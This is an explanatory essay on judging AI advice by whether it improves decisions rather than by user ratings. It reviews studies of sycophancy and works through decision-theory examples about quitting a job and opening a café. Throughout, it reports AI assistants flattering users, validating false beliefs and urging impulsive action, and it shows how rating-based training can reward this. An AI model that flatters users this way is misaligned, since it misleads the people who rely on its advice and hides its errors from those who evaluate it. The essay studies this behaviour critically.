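# Measuring whether AI advice improves decisions, not only whether users like it

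## What decision value means and how it differs from approval

We can judge advice from AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude in two different ways, by whether people like it or by whether it improves their decisions. Suppose an office manager is leaning toward quitting her job with nothing else lined up. She describes her boss to an assistant and asks whether she should go. The assistant agrees that leaving makes sense, gives well-worded reasons and offers to draft the letter. She gives the answer a thumbs up and hands in her notice on Monday, as she would have done without asking anyone.

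This exchange went well by the measures developers usually collect. But the advice did not change what she did, so it cannot have improved her decision, even if quitting turns out very well.

Many people are in her position. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) surveyed US adults in May 2026 and found that 43% of chatbot users consult chatbots for major decisions. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* found in a June 2026 survey that 15% of all US adults use chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor.

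### Four things to measure

Someone who wanted to evaluate the office manager's exchange could measure any of four things:

- The quality of the text. Is it accurate, and does it mention the reasons to stay as well as the reasons to go? A grader needs only the transcript.
- Her approval, meaning what she says or shows about the advice when she receives it: a thumbs up, a star rating, a preference for this answer over another, a wish to use the assistant again.
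- The change in her decision, which is the difference between what she did and what she would have done.
- The outcome: her income a year later, say, or her health.

Researchers can easily measure one of these and discuss the result as if they had measured another. In the Pew survey, 47% of the people who use chatbots for health called the information extremely or very helpful, and another 48% called it somewhat helpful. These figures measure approval. Rainie and Anderson's finding that 39% of users think AI has improved their decision-making (6% think it has made it worse) is more or less an approval figure too, since the respondents could not see the decisions they would have made without a chatbot.

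Measures of text quality have the same limitation. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, took a random sample of a million conversations and found that about 6% sought personal guidance. An automatic grader then checked those for sycophancy, which means agreeing with, validating or flattering the user beyond what the facts support. It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead.

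### Decision value as a comparison

Decision value is how much the advice improves the decision-maker's expected outcome, compared with deciding without it. The expected outcome is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. The choice the decision-maker would make without the advice is called the baseline decision.

Suppose 100 people in the office manager's position ask for advice, all of them leaning toward quitting. Quitting is the better choice for 70 of them and staying is better for the other 30, and a wrong choice costs $10,000 either way. An assistant that agrees with everybody changes no decisions, so its decision value is zero. A more candid assistant talks 20 of the 30 out of quitting, but also wrongly talks 5 of the 70 out of it. Twenty people each save $10,000 and five each lose $10,000, for a net gain of $150,000, or $1,500 for each person who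 asked.

Of the 100, 75 still quit, as they would have done anyway. To them, the candid assistant may look exactly like the flatterer. It is worth consulting because it would often have objected had their circumstances been different. This complicates the verdict on the office manager a little. The answer she got changed nothing, but whether it was worth asking depends on what the assistant tells people who are about to make a mistake, and we can't learn that from one answer alone.

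"Baseline decision" can mean what the person would have done without the advice or the best choice open to someone with no advice, and the two can differ greatly. If only 40 of the 100 people in the example should quit, an assistant that tells everyone to stay, without considering anything about their jobs, saves 60 people from a mistake and pushes 40 into one. That is a gain of $2,000 a head over what these people would have done. But the advice is worth nothing compared with the best choice open to someone with no advice, because a person who knew only the overall odds would have stayed anyway. Decision theorists call this stricter measure the value of information. Both figures are correct. The $2,000 is what the advice gains for people given how they actually decide, and the zero shows that it carried no information about anyone's particular case.

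We have to estimate decision value over many cases, because one person's outcome is weak evidence of whether the advice helped. The office manager might find a better job within a week because a competitor happened to be hiring, and sound advice will sometimes be followed by disaster. Suppose advice raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 60%, which would be a big effect. A single good outcome is then only 1.2 times as likely with the advice as without it. Even comparing 100 advised people with 100 unadvised people would be unreliable, because the typical chance error in measuring the 10-percentage-point difference is about 7 points. With 1,000 people in each group, the error falls to about 2 points.

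### Random assignment and the standard deviation

Even with many cases, researchers can't tell whether advice helped if the people who take it differ from those who don't, and they generally do. People who take advice may be more motivated, or in worse trouble to begin with. The standard remedy is to choose at random who gets the advice, which makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured. If the groups' outcomes then differ by more than chance would produce, the advice is the likely cause.

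The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to talk for 20 minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o, either about a personal matter (health, career or relationships) or about their hobbies (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Two to three weeks later, about 75% of people in the personal-advice groups said they had followed the advice, but there was no lasting difference in well-being between the randomly assigned groups. Those who had followed the personal advice did report a larger improvement in well-being than those who had not. This does not show that the advice worked, because people in the hobby group who had acted on the chatbot's suggestions also improved more than those who had not, and by at least as much. Perhaps people who are ready to change something in their lives both follow suggestions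 and feel better.

This does not show that the advice was worthless. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial compared personal advice with casual chat. General well-being is also only a rough measure of whether someone made the right decision about a job.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, came closer to the office manager's case. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to split money between a savings account and an investment fund, how much to give a stranger, or what a taxpayer owes. Participants stated their initial leaning, the option they favoured before any advice, and were then randomly assigned to decide straight away, chat with an ordinary AI assistant first, or chat first with one instructed to be more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann separately recorded the arguments the chatbot raised, participants'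 opinions of the chat (how useful and enjoyable it was, and whether they wanted the same chatbot again), and their final choices.

The ordinary chatbot's text was clearly sycophantic. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning than if it opposed it. Even so, the chat brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in the tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% predicted that the chat would push people further in the direction they already leaned.

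The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely individual results spread around their average. Researchers use it as a unit so that they can average outcomes measured in dollars, hours and percentages, as in this trial. If results follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.12 SD moves someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th, which is a small improvement. The figure also doesn't reflect the stakes, since a gain on a puzzle with a $3 prize and a gain on choosing a mortgage can both be 0.12 SD. Still, the accuracy result does estimate how much decisions improved compared with what people do without a chat. The 0.22 SD result shows only that choices moved away from people's initial leanings, which helps only if those leanings were wrong.

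### How approval enters an assistant's development

Developers rely heavily on approval when they build assistants, probably in large part because a thumbs up arrives in seconds, while experiments like these are slow.

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text, then train it further to behave as an assistant. In the common method, raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a separate "preference model" (or "reward model") that scores any answer. The gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that raters would prefer one answer to the other. Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each, and in the usual formula a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that raters would prefer the higher-scoring answer. The assistant then writes answers, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring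 kinds of answer more likely.

OpenAI measures approval again before releasing a model. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after it withdrew an overly agreeable GPT-4o update in April 2025, the company tries a candidate model on a small number of users and looks at thumbs up and down, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and patterns of use. OpenAI also trains for correctness and safety and has experts try out each model, so approval is one signal among several. But ratings and usage figures don't record what users went on to decide or how those decisions turned out.

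Judging advice by approval could reward sycophancy. The office manager wants to hear that she is right, and she rates the answer before she has seen the consequences, so flattery has an advantage over candid advice. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found early evidence of this problem in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Both human raters and preference models sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

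Training can also magnify a slight bias in the ratings. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method just described). In a simplified version of their model, where all agreeing answers share one score and all correcting answers share another,

$$\text{odds of agreeing after training} = \text{odds before} \times e^{\beta \Delta}$$

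where $\Delta$ is the score advantage of agreeing and $\beta$ is how hard training pushes toward high scores, as against staying close to the original model. Say raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time, which makes $\Delta$ about 0.2, and the assistant starts out agreeing with a user's mistake half the time. At $\beta = 1$ it ends up agreeing 55% of the time. At $\beta = 5$ the figure is 73%, and at $\beta = 10$ it is 88%.

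The sign of $\Delta$ matters as much as its size, because the same pressure makes the assistant more candid if raters favour corrections. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that went along with the error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available preference models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the replies that went along with the error scored higher on average. Picking the top-scoring reply from an increasingly large pool made agreement with the error more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

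Human raters favour agreement only modestly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human comparisons. The preferred answer was more often the more validating one than the less validating one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but ties were the most common result in all three collections. The preference for validation was often strongest where the user was right and deserved agreement.

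I would not take much comfort from the averages, though.

The office manager's complaint about her boss might well be a mistaken claim about a moral or interpersonal matter. For such claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on answers to their own questions. In Community Alignment, a collection of judgments by annotators in five countries, it was −2.3 points, so those annotators slightly preferred the answers that validated less.

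## How far user approval tracks the value of advice

A developer choosing between two versions of an assistant usually has plenty of user ratings but knows very little about what users went on to do. Ratings are enough to make the choice if the version users rate higher also improves their decisions more. This probably holds in some settings, but in others the higher-rated version can improve decisions less. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows how ratings can mislead a developer.

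### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25. The company said the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One added a training score, or reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs ratings probably amplified the shift. It did not estimate how much the ratings alone contributed. It also said the ratings are often useful, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong.

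Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the company's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, so the testers had no figure to set against the good ratings. OpenAI went with the users who liked the model, and a week later described this as "the wrong call". On the Sunday after the release, it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On the Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

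The A/B test seems to have worked as a measure of approval, since the users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI's mistake was to treat their approval as evidence that the model was good for them. User feedback also helped change the company's mind over the weekend, so the episode doesn't show that users can't notice flattery. It does show that ratings missed a fault serious enough to force a withdrawal. It doesn't show how much the fault harmed anyone, because OpenAI reported nothing about whether people made worse decisions with the update than without it.

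In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval. Measuring it later gives bad consequences time to appear, but a man who cut off his brother on an assistant's advice may be satisfied a year later because he never learned that the quarrel was a misunderstanding.

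In its fuller account, OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy and would block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. These checks would probably have caught the April update, but they assess the quality of the text and don't measure whether users make better decisions.

### Ratings of real conversations

OpenAI did not publish its ratings, but Anthropic's researchers have published an analysis of theirs. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, which covers conversations that could give a user false beliefs or in which the assistant makes a moral judgment or personal decision for the user. For example, Claude might agree that a user's colleagues are conspiring against her,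 declare a boyfriend "toxic", or write a break-up message word for word.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe distortion of beliefs, appeared in about 1 conversation in 1,300. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind.

Sharma and colleagues took the ratings from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. This was true of all three kinds and consistent across topics.

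A smaller group of conversations contained signs that the potential had become real. Some users had sent a message that Claude drafted, then came back to say things like "I regretted it instantly". Conversations with signs of this kind received fewer thumbs up than average, except that those in which users had adopted false beliefs received more. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, these users appeared to act on the beliefs and continued to rate the conversations favourably.

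This result is weak evidence that people rate advice accurately once they have seen how it turned out, though that may well be true. The result partly follows from how regret was measured. The classifier recognised regret from complaints in the same transcript that the user rated, and people who complain about a conversation tend to give it a thumbs down. If someone regretted the message but never reopened the chat, her regret would not have been recorded, and any thumbs up she had given would still stand. The finding about false beliefs doesn't have this problem, and it is more worrying, because a user who never learns that a belief is false won't lower her rating, however much time passes.

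The above-average ratings are limited evidence. They apply to conversations with potential for harm, which may not have occurred. Some of the users' boyfriends may really have treated them badly, and a ready-made script may be exactly what someone who struggles to find the words needs. Users also choose whether to give a rating, and Anthropic points out that the rated conversations probably over-represent very good and very bad ones. We don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful answer to the same question. People who bring an emotional problem to an assistant may be more grateful for any reply than people who bring a broken spreadsheet, although the consistency across topics counts somewhat against this.

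Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model would favour these answers. They assembled 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over, and generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A preference model that Anthropic had trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers then picked the best answer from larger and larger pools. The share of disempowering answers among those it picked changed little as the pools grew.

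This preference model was better than raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have been, but it offered no protection. The grader that sorted the answers was noisy, and sometimes separated two answers with identical advice because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". Because of this noise, a small effect in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

### Experiments in which people preferred the flatterer

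To test whether flattery itself earns the higher rating, researchers must vary the flattery and hold everything else constant. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this for quarrels between people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

The researchers first measured how readily 11 leading models take the user's side. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average.

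Three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants followed. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined being the poster in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the poster's actions. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with an AI that either took their side or disapproved.

After the live chats, people whose AI had taken their side rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. In one of the two imagined-conflict experiments, the written replies had effects two to three times as large. In the other, the effects fell between those and the live-chat effects. Across the experiments, participants rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to return to the AI with similar questions.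 Many described the AI that agreed with them as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues showed people identical replies but told some that a human had written them and others that an AI had. The human label increased approval, raising the quality rating by 0.64 points and the wish to return by 0.67 points. But it had no significant effect on the advice's influence, measured by how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends.

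Cheng and colleagues' results don't establish whether the agreeable AI made people's decisions worse. In the imagined conflicts, outsiders had judged the person to be in the wrong, so more willingness to apologise looks like an improvement, but nobody had a real relationship at stake. The live chats involved real relationships, but nobody knew who was to blame, and some participants must have had good reason not to apologise. Cheng and colleagues also measured only what people intended to do and did not follow up on what they did.

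Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to one of four groups. One group talked with a sycophantic AI, one with a neutral AI that laid out several perspectives, one with a challenging AI that questioned their views, and one with no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks, mostly about possibly unwise things they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

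Compared with the neutral group, people in the sycophantic group felt more understood by their AI, found the conversations more helpful, and had stronger intentions to act on the advice. But over the three weeks they reported less satisfaction with their dealings with other people, at 5.51 on a 7-point scale against 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference was small (0.20 SD), and Ibrahim and colleagues had preregistered this measure as exploratory. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with others.

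These results make long-term satisfaction look less promising as a remedy. Users rated the sycophantic AI as more helpful throughout the three weeks and felt increasingly understood by it. A developer choosing by the ratings after three weeks would still have picked the sycophantic version.

Ibrahim and colleagues also asked why people like sycophantic AI. They had 500 people try all three AIs without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. In a separate experiment with 391 people, the sycophantic AI scored well above the neutral one on emotional support (by 0.54 SD) and on recognising the person's strengths (by 0.73 SD), but about the same on practical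 information.

People may enjoy an assistant's company without thinking its advice is better, and a developer who asks only "which would you like to keep talking to?" can't tell the two apart. Asking users to rate the information might be more useful. But participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the flattering replies higher in quality, so a better question is unlikely to solve the whole problem.

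### An experiment in which they did not

The trial by Conlon and Schwardmann is the main evidence on the other side. Unlike Cheng and colleagues' experiments, it included decisions made with no chat. Each person made three or four decisions in each condition: no chat, the ordinary chatbot and the more sycophantic one. The chats lasted about three minutes. Most of the 30 tasks paid real money depending on the choice, and seven had a correct answer.

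The ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 SD closer together and raised accuracy by 0.12 SD. The more sycophantic version had one extra instruction, to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Of its arguments, 77% supported the user's side, compared with 62% for the ordinary chatbot. People who used it ended up about as far apart as they would have been with no chat. It also mentioned fewer facts and, in tasks with a correct answer, gave that answer less often.

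Participants liked the chatbot slightly less, rating it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on 5-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again. Approval and information moved in the same direction, as a developer would hope.

The two effects were very unequal in size, though. The extra flattery wiped out almost the whole effect of the chat on people's choices, but lowered the usefulness rating by only 0.07 points. Conlon and Schwardmann could detect the drop in ratings because they had about 10,000 rated chats, which brought the typical chance error down to 0.017 points. With 1,000 chats, the error would have been about 0.054 points, too large to distinguish the drop from noise. By comparison, people rated chats with the newer GPT-5.2 as 0.18 points more useful than chats with GPT-4o. Ratings can respond much more strongly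 to other differences between models than to the one that matters for the decision.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports a more extreme case of the same mismatch. It compared advice from a language model, advice from a person and no advice, for a decision with real rewards. Participants rated the quality of the model's advice 3.72 on average and the human advice 2.63. Neither kind of advice changed what people did or made them significantly more confident. With only about 420 participants, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as 0.12 SD, but the large difference in ratings clearly did not come with a large difference in behaviour.

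### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they compared different things.

| Experiment | Advice compared | Decisions | Which advice people liked more | What else the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | AI that takes the user's side; AI that disapproves | A real past conflict | The AI that takes their side | Feeling in the right; intention to make amends |
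| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI; no AI | Everyday personal dilemmas | The sycophantic AI | Satisfaction with other people |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary AI; more sycophantic AI; no chat | 30 short tasks, mostly paid | The ordinary AI, narrowly | Final choices; accuracy in seven tasks |
| *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* | AI; human; no advice | A decision with real rewards | The AI | Behaviour; confidence |

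The studies probably disagree about approval mostly because they made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with disapproval, which hardly anyone enjoys. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an agreeable chatbot with a gushing one. People may dislike both criticism and excessive flattery.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared AIs with different levels of sycophancy. Users rated their satisfaction with an ordinary AI at 4.41 out of 5 on average, and with an "objective" one at 3.76. Trust was also lower for the objective AI, at 3.73 compared with 4.26. Two deliberately sycophantic versions did not differ significantly from the ordinary AI on either measure. The objective version also scored lower on respect, so users may have been reacting partly to a cold manner and not only to its candour.

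If this pattern is general, a developer who follows ratings has little reason to add flattery and a strong reason not to remove any. Conlon and Schwardmann's results fit this. They sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, and every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. They suggest that companies may already be close to the level of validation users like best.

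The level of sycophancy that users like best may not be the level that helps them most. Conlon and Schwardmann did not test a chatbot less sycophantic than the ordinary one, so we can't tell from their trial whether people would have decided better with a more candid one. People might have, since choices converged more in conversations where the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing arguments, but this is only a correlation. The comparison in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* suggests that users would rate the more candid version lower whether or not it improved their decisions.

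The choice of comparison group also affects how to interpret the harm that Cheng and colleagues found. They had no neutral AI and no group without an AI, partly because people often took "neutral" replies as quiet agreement. The gap between their groups could therefore come from the sycophantic AI making people stubborn or from the critical AI making them contrite. Ibrahim and colleagues ran an additional experiment with 1,099 people that compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one after a single conversation about a conflict. The sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that much of the original gap came from the critical AI. The evidence is not conclusive, because blaming the other person is different from feeling in the right, and a neutral reply may itself be mildly flattering.

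Another difference is that Cheng and colleagues measured how people felt and what they intended, while Conlon and Schwardmann measured what people chose. Attitudes and choices can respond differently even within one experiment. In Conlon and Schwardmann's trial, the more sycophantic chatbot left the gap between opposite-leaning people's choices about where it would have been without a chat, but it widened the gap in their convictions by 0.12 SD. People became surer that they were on the right side of the question but chose much as they would have anyway. With only one of these measures, a researcher would have concluded either that sycophancy pushes people apart or that it has no effect.

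Finally, the decisions were of different kinds. A question about how much tax someone owes has an answer, and a chatbot that gives the right one can help a lot in three minutes, even if it also flatters the user. In a quarrel with a sister, the chatbot has only the user's side of the story, so it can offer little beyond an opinion of the user's conduct, which flattery distorts. Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks did include moral ones, such as how much to give to a stranger. The chat's effect there was smaller (0.07 SD of convergence), but they could not distinguish it from either zero or the effect in the other tasks. Their participants were splitting a few dollars with strangers, so the results are weak evidence about advice on a marriage.

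### When approval is a fair guide

In the earlier example, 100 people lean toward quitting, and 70 of them are right to. The flatterer agrees with all 100, so its advice is worth nothing. The candid assistant talks 20 people out of a mistake and 5 out of a good move. For ratings to track the value of advice, users would have to rate the candid assistant higher than the flatterer.

Suppose people give a thumbs up to 90% of answers that agree with them and 60% of answers that don't. If 100 people rate their answers immediately, a flattering assistant that agrees with all of them gets 90 thumbs up. A candid assistant that agrees with 75 and disagrees with 25 gets 67.5 + 15 = 82.5. The flattering assistant therefore rates higher, even though its advice is worthless.

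Now suppose they rate the advice a year later, and only 20% of those who quit and came to regret it still give a thumbs up. Those who stayed never see how quitting would have gone, so 60% of them still give a thumbs up.

- The flatterer's 70 successful quitters give it 63 thumbs up and its 30 unsuccessful ones give it 6, for a total of 69.
- The candid assistant gets 58.5 from its 65 successful quitters, 2 from its 10 unsuccessful ones and 15 from the 25 who stayed, for a total of 75.5.

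The ranking is now correct, which is the idea behind training on hindsight feedback. But this works only if people recognise a bad result and connect it to the advice. If half of the unsuccessful quitters blame the job market and rate the advice as highly as before, the flatterer gets 79.5 and the candid assistant 79, so waiting no longer corrects the ranking. In all of these cases, the ratings from the 20 people whom the candid assistant saved from a mistake don't reflect that benefit, because they can't see the disaster they avoided.

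User approval is a fair proxy for the value of advice when results are quick, visible and easy to check. Suppose a user asks how to get rid of an error message and tries the suggested command. By the time she rates the advice, she has seen whether it worked, and she knows what would have happened without it, because the error was on her screen a minute earlier. Individual ratings will still be noisy, but the noise averages out over thousands of users. However, ratings cover only what users can see, and code that runs perfectly can contain a security hole that nobody discovers for a year.

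Approval is a poor proxy where these conditions fail, as they do for most big personal decisions. The result of a career change arrives late and is mixed up with everything else that happened, and in the UK trial of personal advice, most people followed what the chatbot told them without any lasting gain in well-being. Approval is an even worse proxy when the user badly wants a particular answer, because a flattering reply is rewarding immediately, whatever the outcome. Advice can also harm someone who has no chance to rate it, such as a person the user owes an apology. When Cheng and colleagues' participants wrote to the other person in their conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

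Many uses, such as study plans or small investments, fall somewhere in between, and for these a developer has to check whether ratings track outcomes. The developer can randomly assign users to one of two versions, collect ratings from everyone and outcomes from as many as possible, and see whether the version with better ratings also has better outcomes. One comparison isn't enough, because the better-rated version would have better outcomes half the time even if ratings were useless. If it does in five independent comparisons out of five, luck is an unlikely explanation, since that would happen only about 1 time in 32 with useless ratings.

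## Writing down the decision and computing what advice is worth

To check whether ratings track the value of advice, a developer needs a figure for that value. We can compute one using decision theory if we can write down the person's options, the possible outcomes, and how good or bad each outcome would be. This is hard for a quarrel with a brother, where people disagree about what a good outcome is, but easier for a business decision, where most of what matters is money.

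Suppose many café owners are each thinking of opening a second branch, and without advice they all would. A new branch succeeds 40% of the time, earning its owner $60,000, and fails 60% of the time, costing her $50,000. Each owner asks an AI assistant whether to go ahead.

### The calculation step by step

1. List the actions. An owner can expand or stay as she is.
2. List the possible states of the world, meaning the facts that determine how each action turns out but that she can't yet see. Here a branch either would succeed or would fail.
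3. Give each state a probability before any advice: 40% and 60%.
4. Give each combination of action and state a payoff. Expanding pays $60,000 or −$50,000, and staying pays nothing either way.
5. Choose the baseline decision: the best choice open to someone with no advice, or what the owners would have done.
6. For each message the adviser might send, update the probabilities and find the action with the highest expected payoff. Average those payoffs over the messages, according to how often the adviser sends each one, and subtract the expected payoff of the baseline.

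*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same elements for a decision about whether to carry an umbrella. The loss is 100 for getting caught in the rain without one and 50 for carrying one on a dry day. When the only question is whether to protect against some event, as in this example, the payoffs can be summarized by a single number, the cost-loss ratio.

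For the café owners, expanding every time yields 0.4 × 60,000 − 0.6 × 50,000 = −$6,000 on average, while staying yields zero. So an owner with no advice should stay, although all of them lean toward expanding.

An adviser that is right 80% of the time in both states recommends expanding to 80% of the owners whose branches would succeed and to 20% of those whose branches would fail, which is 32% and 12% of all owners. Among the 44% who are advised to expand, the chance of success is 32/44, or about 73%, and expanding is worth $30,000 on average. The other 56% are advised to stay, and they should, because their chance of success is only 14%. Following the adviser therefore yields an average of 0.44 × 30,000 = $13,200 per owner.

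The advice is therefore worth $13,200 compared with the best choice the owners could make without it. It is worth $19,200 compared with what they would have done, because following it also avoids the $6,000 loss from their original policy. A leaflet with the sentence "most second branches lose money" would have prevented that $6,000 loss too, if the owners had believed it.

In symbols, the value of information is

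$$\sum_m P(m)\,\max_a \sum_s P(s\mid m)\,u(a,s)\;-\;\max_a \sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

where $m$ is a message, $a$ an action, $s$ a state and $u(a,s)$ the payoff. The part before the minus sign is the expected payoff of the best action after each message, averaged over messages. The part after it is the payoff of the best action with no message. To measure the gain over what people would have done, we replace the second part with the expected payoff of their actual choices.

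The decision analyst Ronald Howard calculated the value of information this way in *Information Value Theory* (1966), using the example of a company bidding for a contract. He asked how much the company should pay to learn the lowest competing bid before submitting its own. In 1951 and 1953, the mathematician David Blackwell had already worked out when one source of information is better than another regardless of the payoffs.

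The café example gives the probabilities, but in practice someone has to estimate them. Guo and colleagues describe how to do this from past cases that record the person's decision, the adviser's message and the result. An analyst fits one statistical model that predicts the result from the person's decision alone, and another that also uses the message. The analyst then uses each model to choose the action with the highest expected payoff in every case. The estimated value of the message is the average payoff the second model's actions would have produced, minus the average for the first model's actions. The analyst should test both models on cases not used to fit them, and check that the predicted probabilities match how often the results occur.

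This calculation needs results for the option an owner didn't choose, but the result of expanding is missing for any owner who stays. Records from before the assistant existed would be the most useful, because every owner expanded then and the result of each expansion is visible.

### The most and the least that advice can be worth

An adviser that was never wrong would tell only the 40% of owners whose branches would succeed to open them, which yields an average of 0.4 × 60,000 = $24,000 per owner. This is the value of perfect information, the most that any advice could be worth. A developer can compute it before building anything. If perfect advice would be worth only $5, an expensive trial of imperfect advice is probably a waste of money.

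The 80% adviser reaches 55% of the ceiling, but value doesn't rise in proportion to accuracy. An adviser that is right 55% of the time in both states does better than chance, yet it adds nothing over the best uninformed choice, because even when it recommends expanding, success is still too unlikely to justify the risk. Value starts to rise at about 55.6% accuracy, and each percentage point above that adds $540.

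The value can't fall below zero for someone who uses the message correctly, because they can still do what they would have done without it and will switch only when switching has a higher expected payoff. The University of Illinois' *Techniques for Engineering Decisions* course teaches both limits, and adds that the value is exactly zero when every message leads to the same decision. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI advice. In this framework, the formula gives the most that anyone could gain from a signal over the best uninformed choice, and people who misuse a good signal can end up worse off than with no signal.

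Using a message correctly is a demanding condition. The owner has to know how often the adviser says "expand" when it shouldn't.

### When one adviser beats another for every decision

Suppose a developer trains the 80% adviser to be more agreeable, and it replaces a random half of its verdicts with "expand". It then says "expand" to 90% of the owners whose branches would succeed and to 60% of the others. Owners who hear "expand" and would succeed make up 36% of all owners, and so do those who hear it and would fail. An owner who hears "expand" therefore has an even chance of success, and expanding is worth $5,000 to her on average. Following this adviser yields an average of 0.72 × $5,000 = $3,600 across all owners.

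| Adviser | Average result if owners follow it | Gain over what they would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | −$6,000 | $0 |
| Replaces half its verdicts with agreement | $3,600 | $9,600 |
| Right 80% of the time | $13,200 | $19,200 |
| Never wrong | $24,000 | $30,000 |

Without advice, the best choice is to stay, which yields zero, so the middle column also gives each adviser's value over that choice. The top row is an exception, because an owner who knew what that adviser was like would ignore its advice and get zero.

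Replacing half the verdicts halves the gain over what the owners would have done, but it cuts the value over the best uninformed choice by 73%. If the developer replaced 70% of the verdicts, the value over the best uninformed choice would be zero, because a verdict of "expand" would no longer be a good enough reason to expand. The adviser would still save these particular owners $5,760 each, because it would still talk some of them out of opening a bad branch.

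The more agreeable adviser is worse for the café owners, and would be for anyone else with a stake in whether the branches succeed. An owner who has the original adviser can reproduce the agreeable one's advice by flipping a coin after each verdict and reading the verdict as "expand" if the coin lands heads. She can therefore achieve anything with the original adviser that she could with the agreeable one.

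Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, generalized this idea. He called one signal more informative than another if, in every decision problem, it allows any result that the other allows. He proved that this holds whenever we can produce the second signal from the first by adding noise that, like the coin flip, doesn't depend on the true state. He also proved the converse for two states. Other mathematicians soon extended the converse to any number of states for signals with finitely many possible messages, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, extended it to signals with infinitely many. Börgers's *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (2023) gives a modern proof and calls the noise by its usual name, "garbling".

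So random agreement is a pure loss, which is a stronger claim than that it lowers accuracy. The result doesn't cover an assistant that agrees more but also has new information, because random agreement can't add information.

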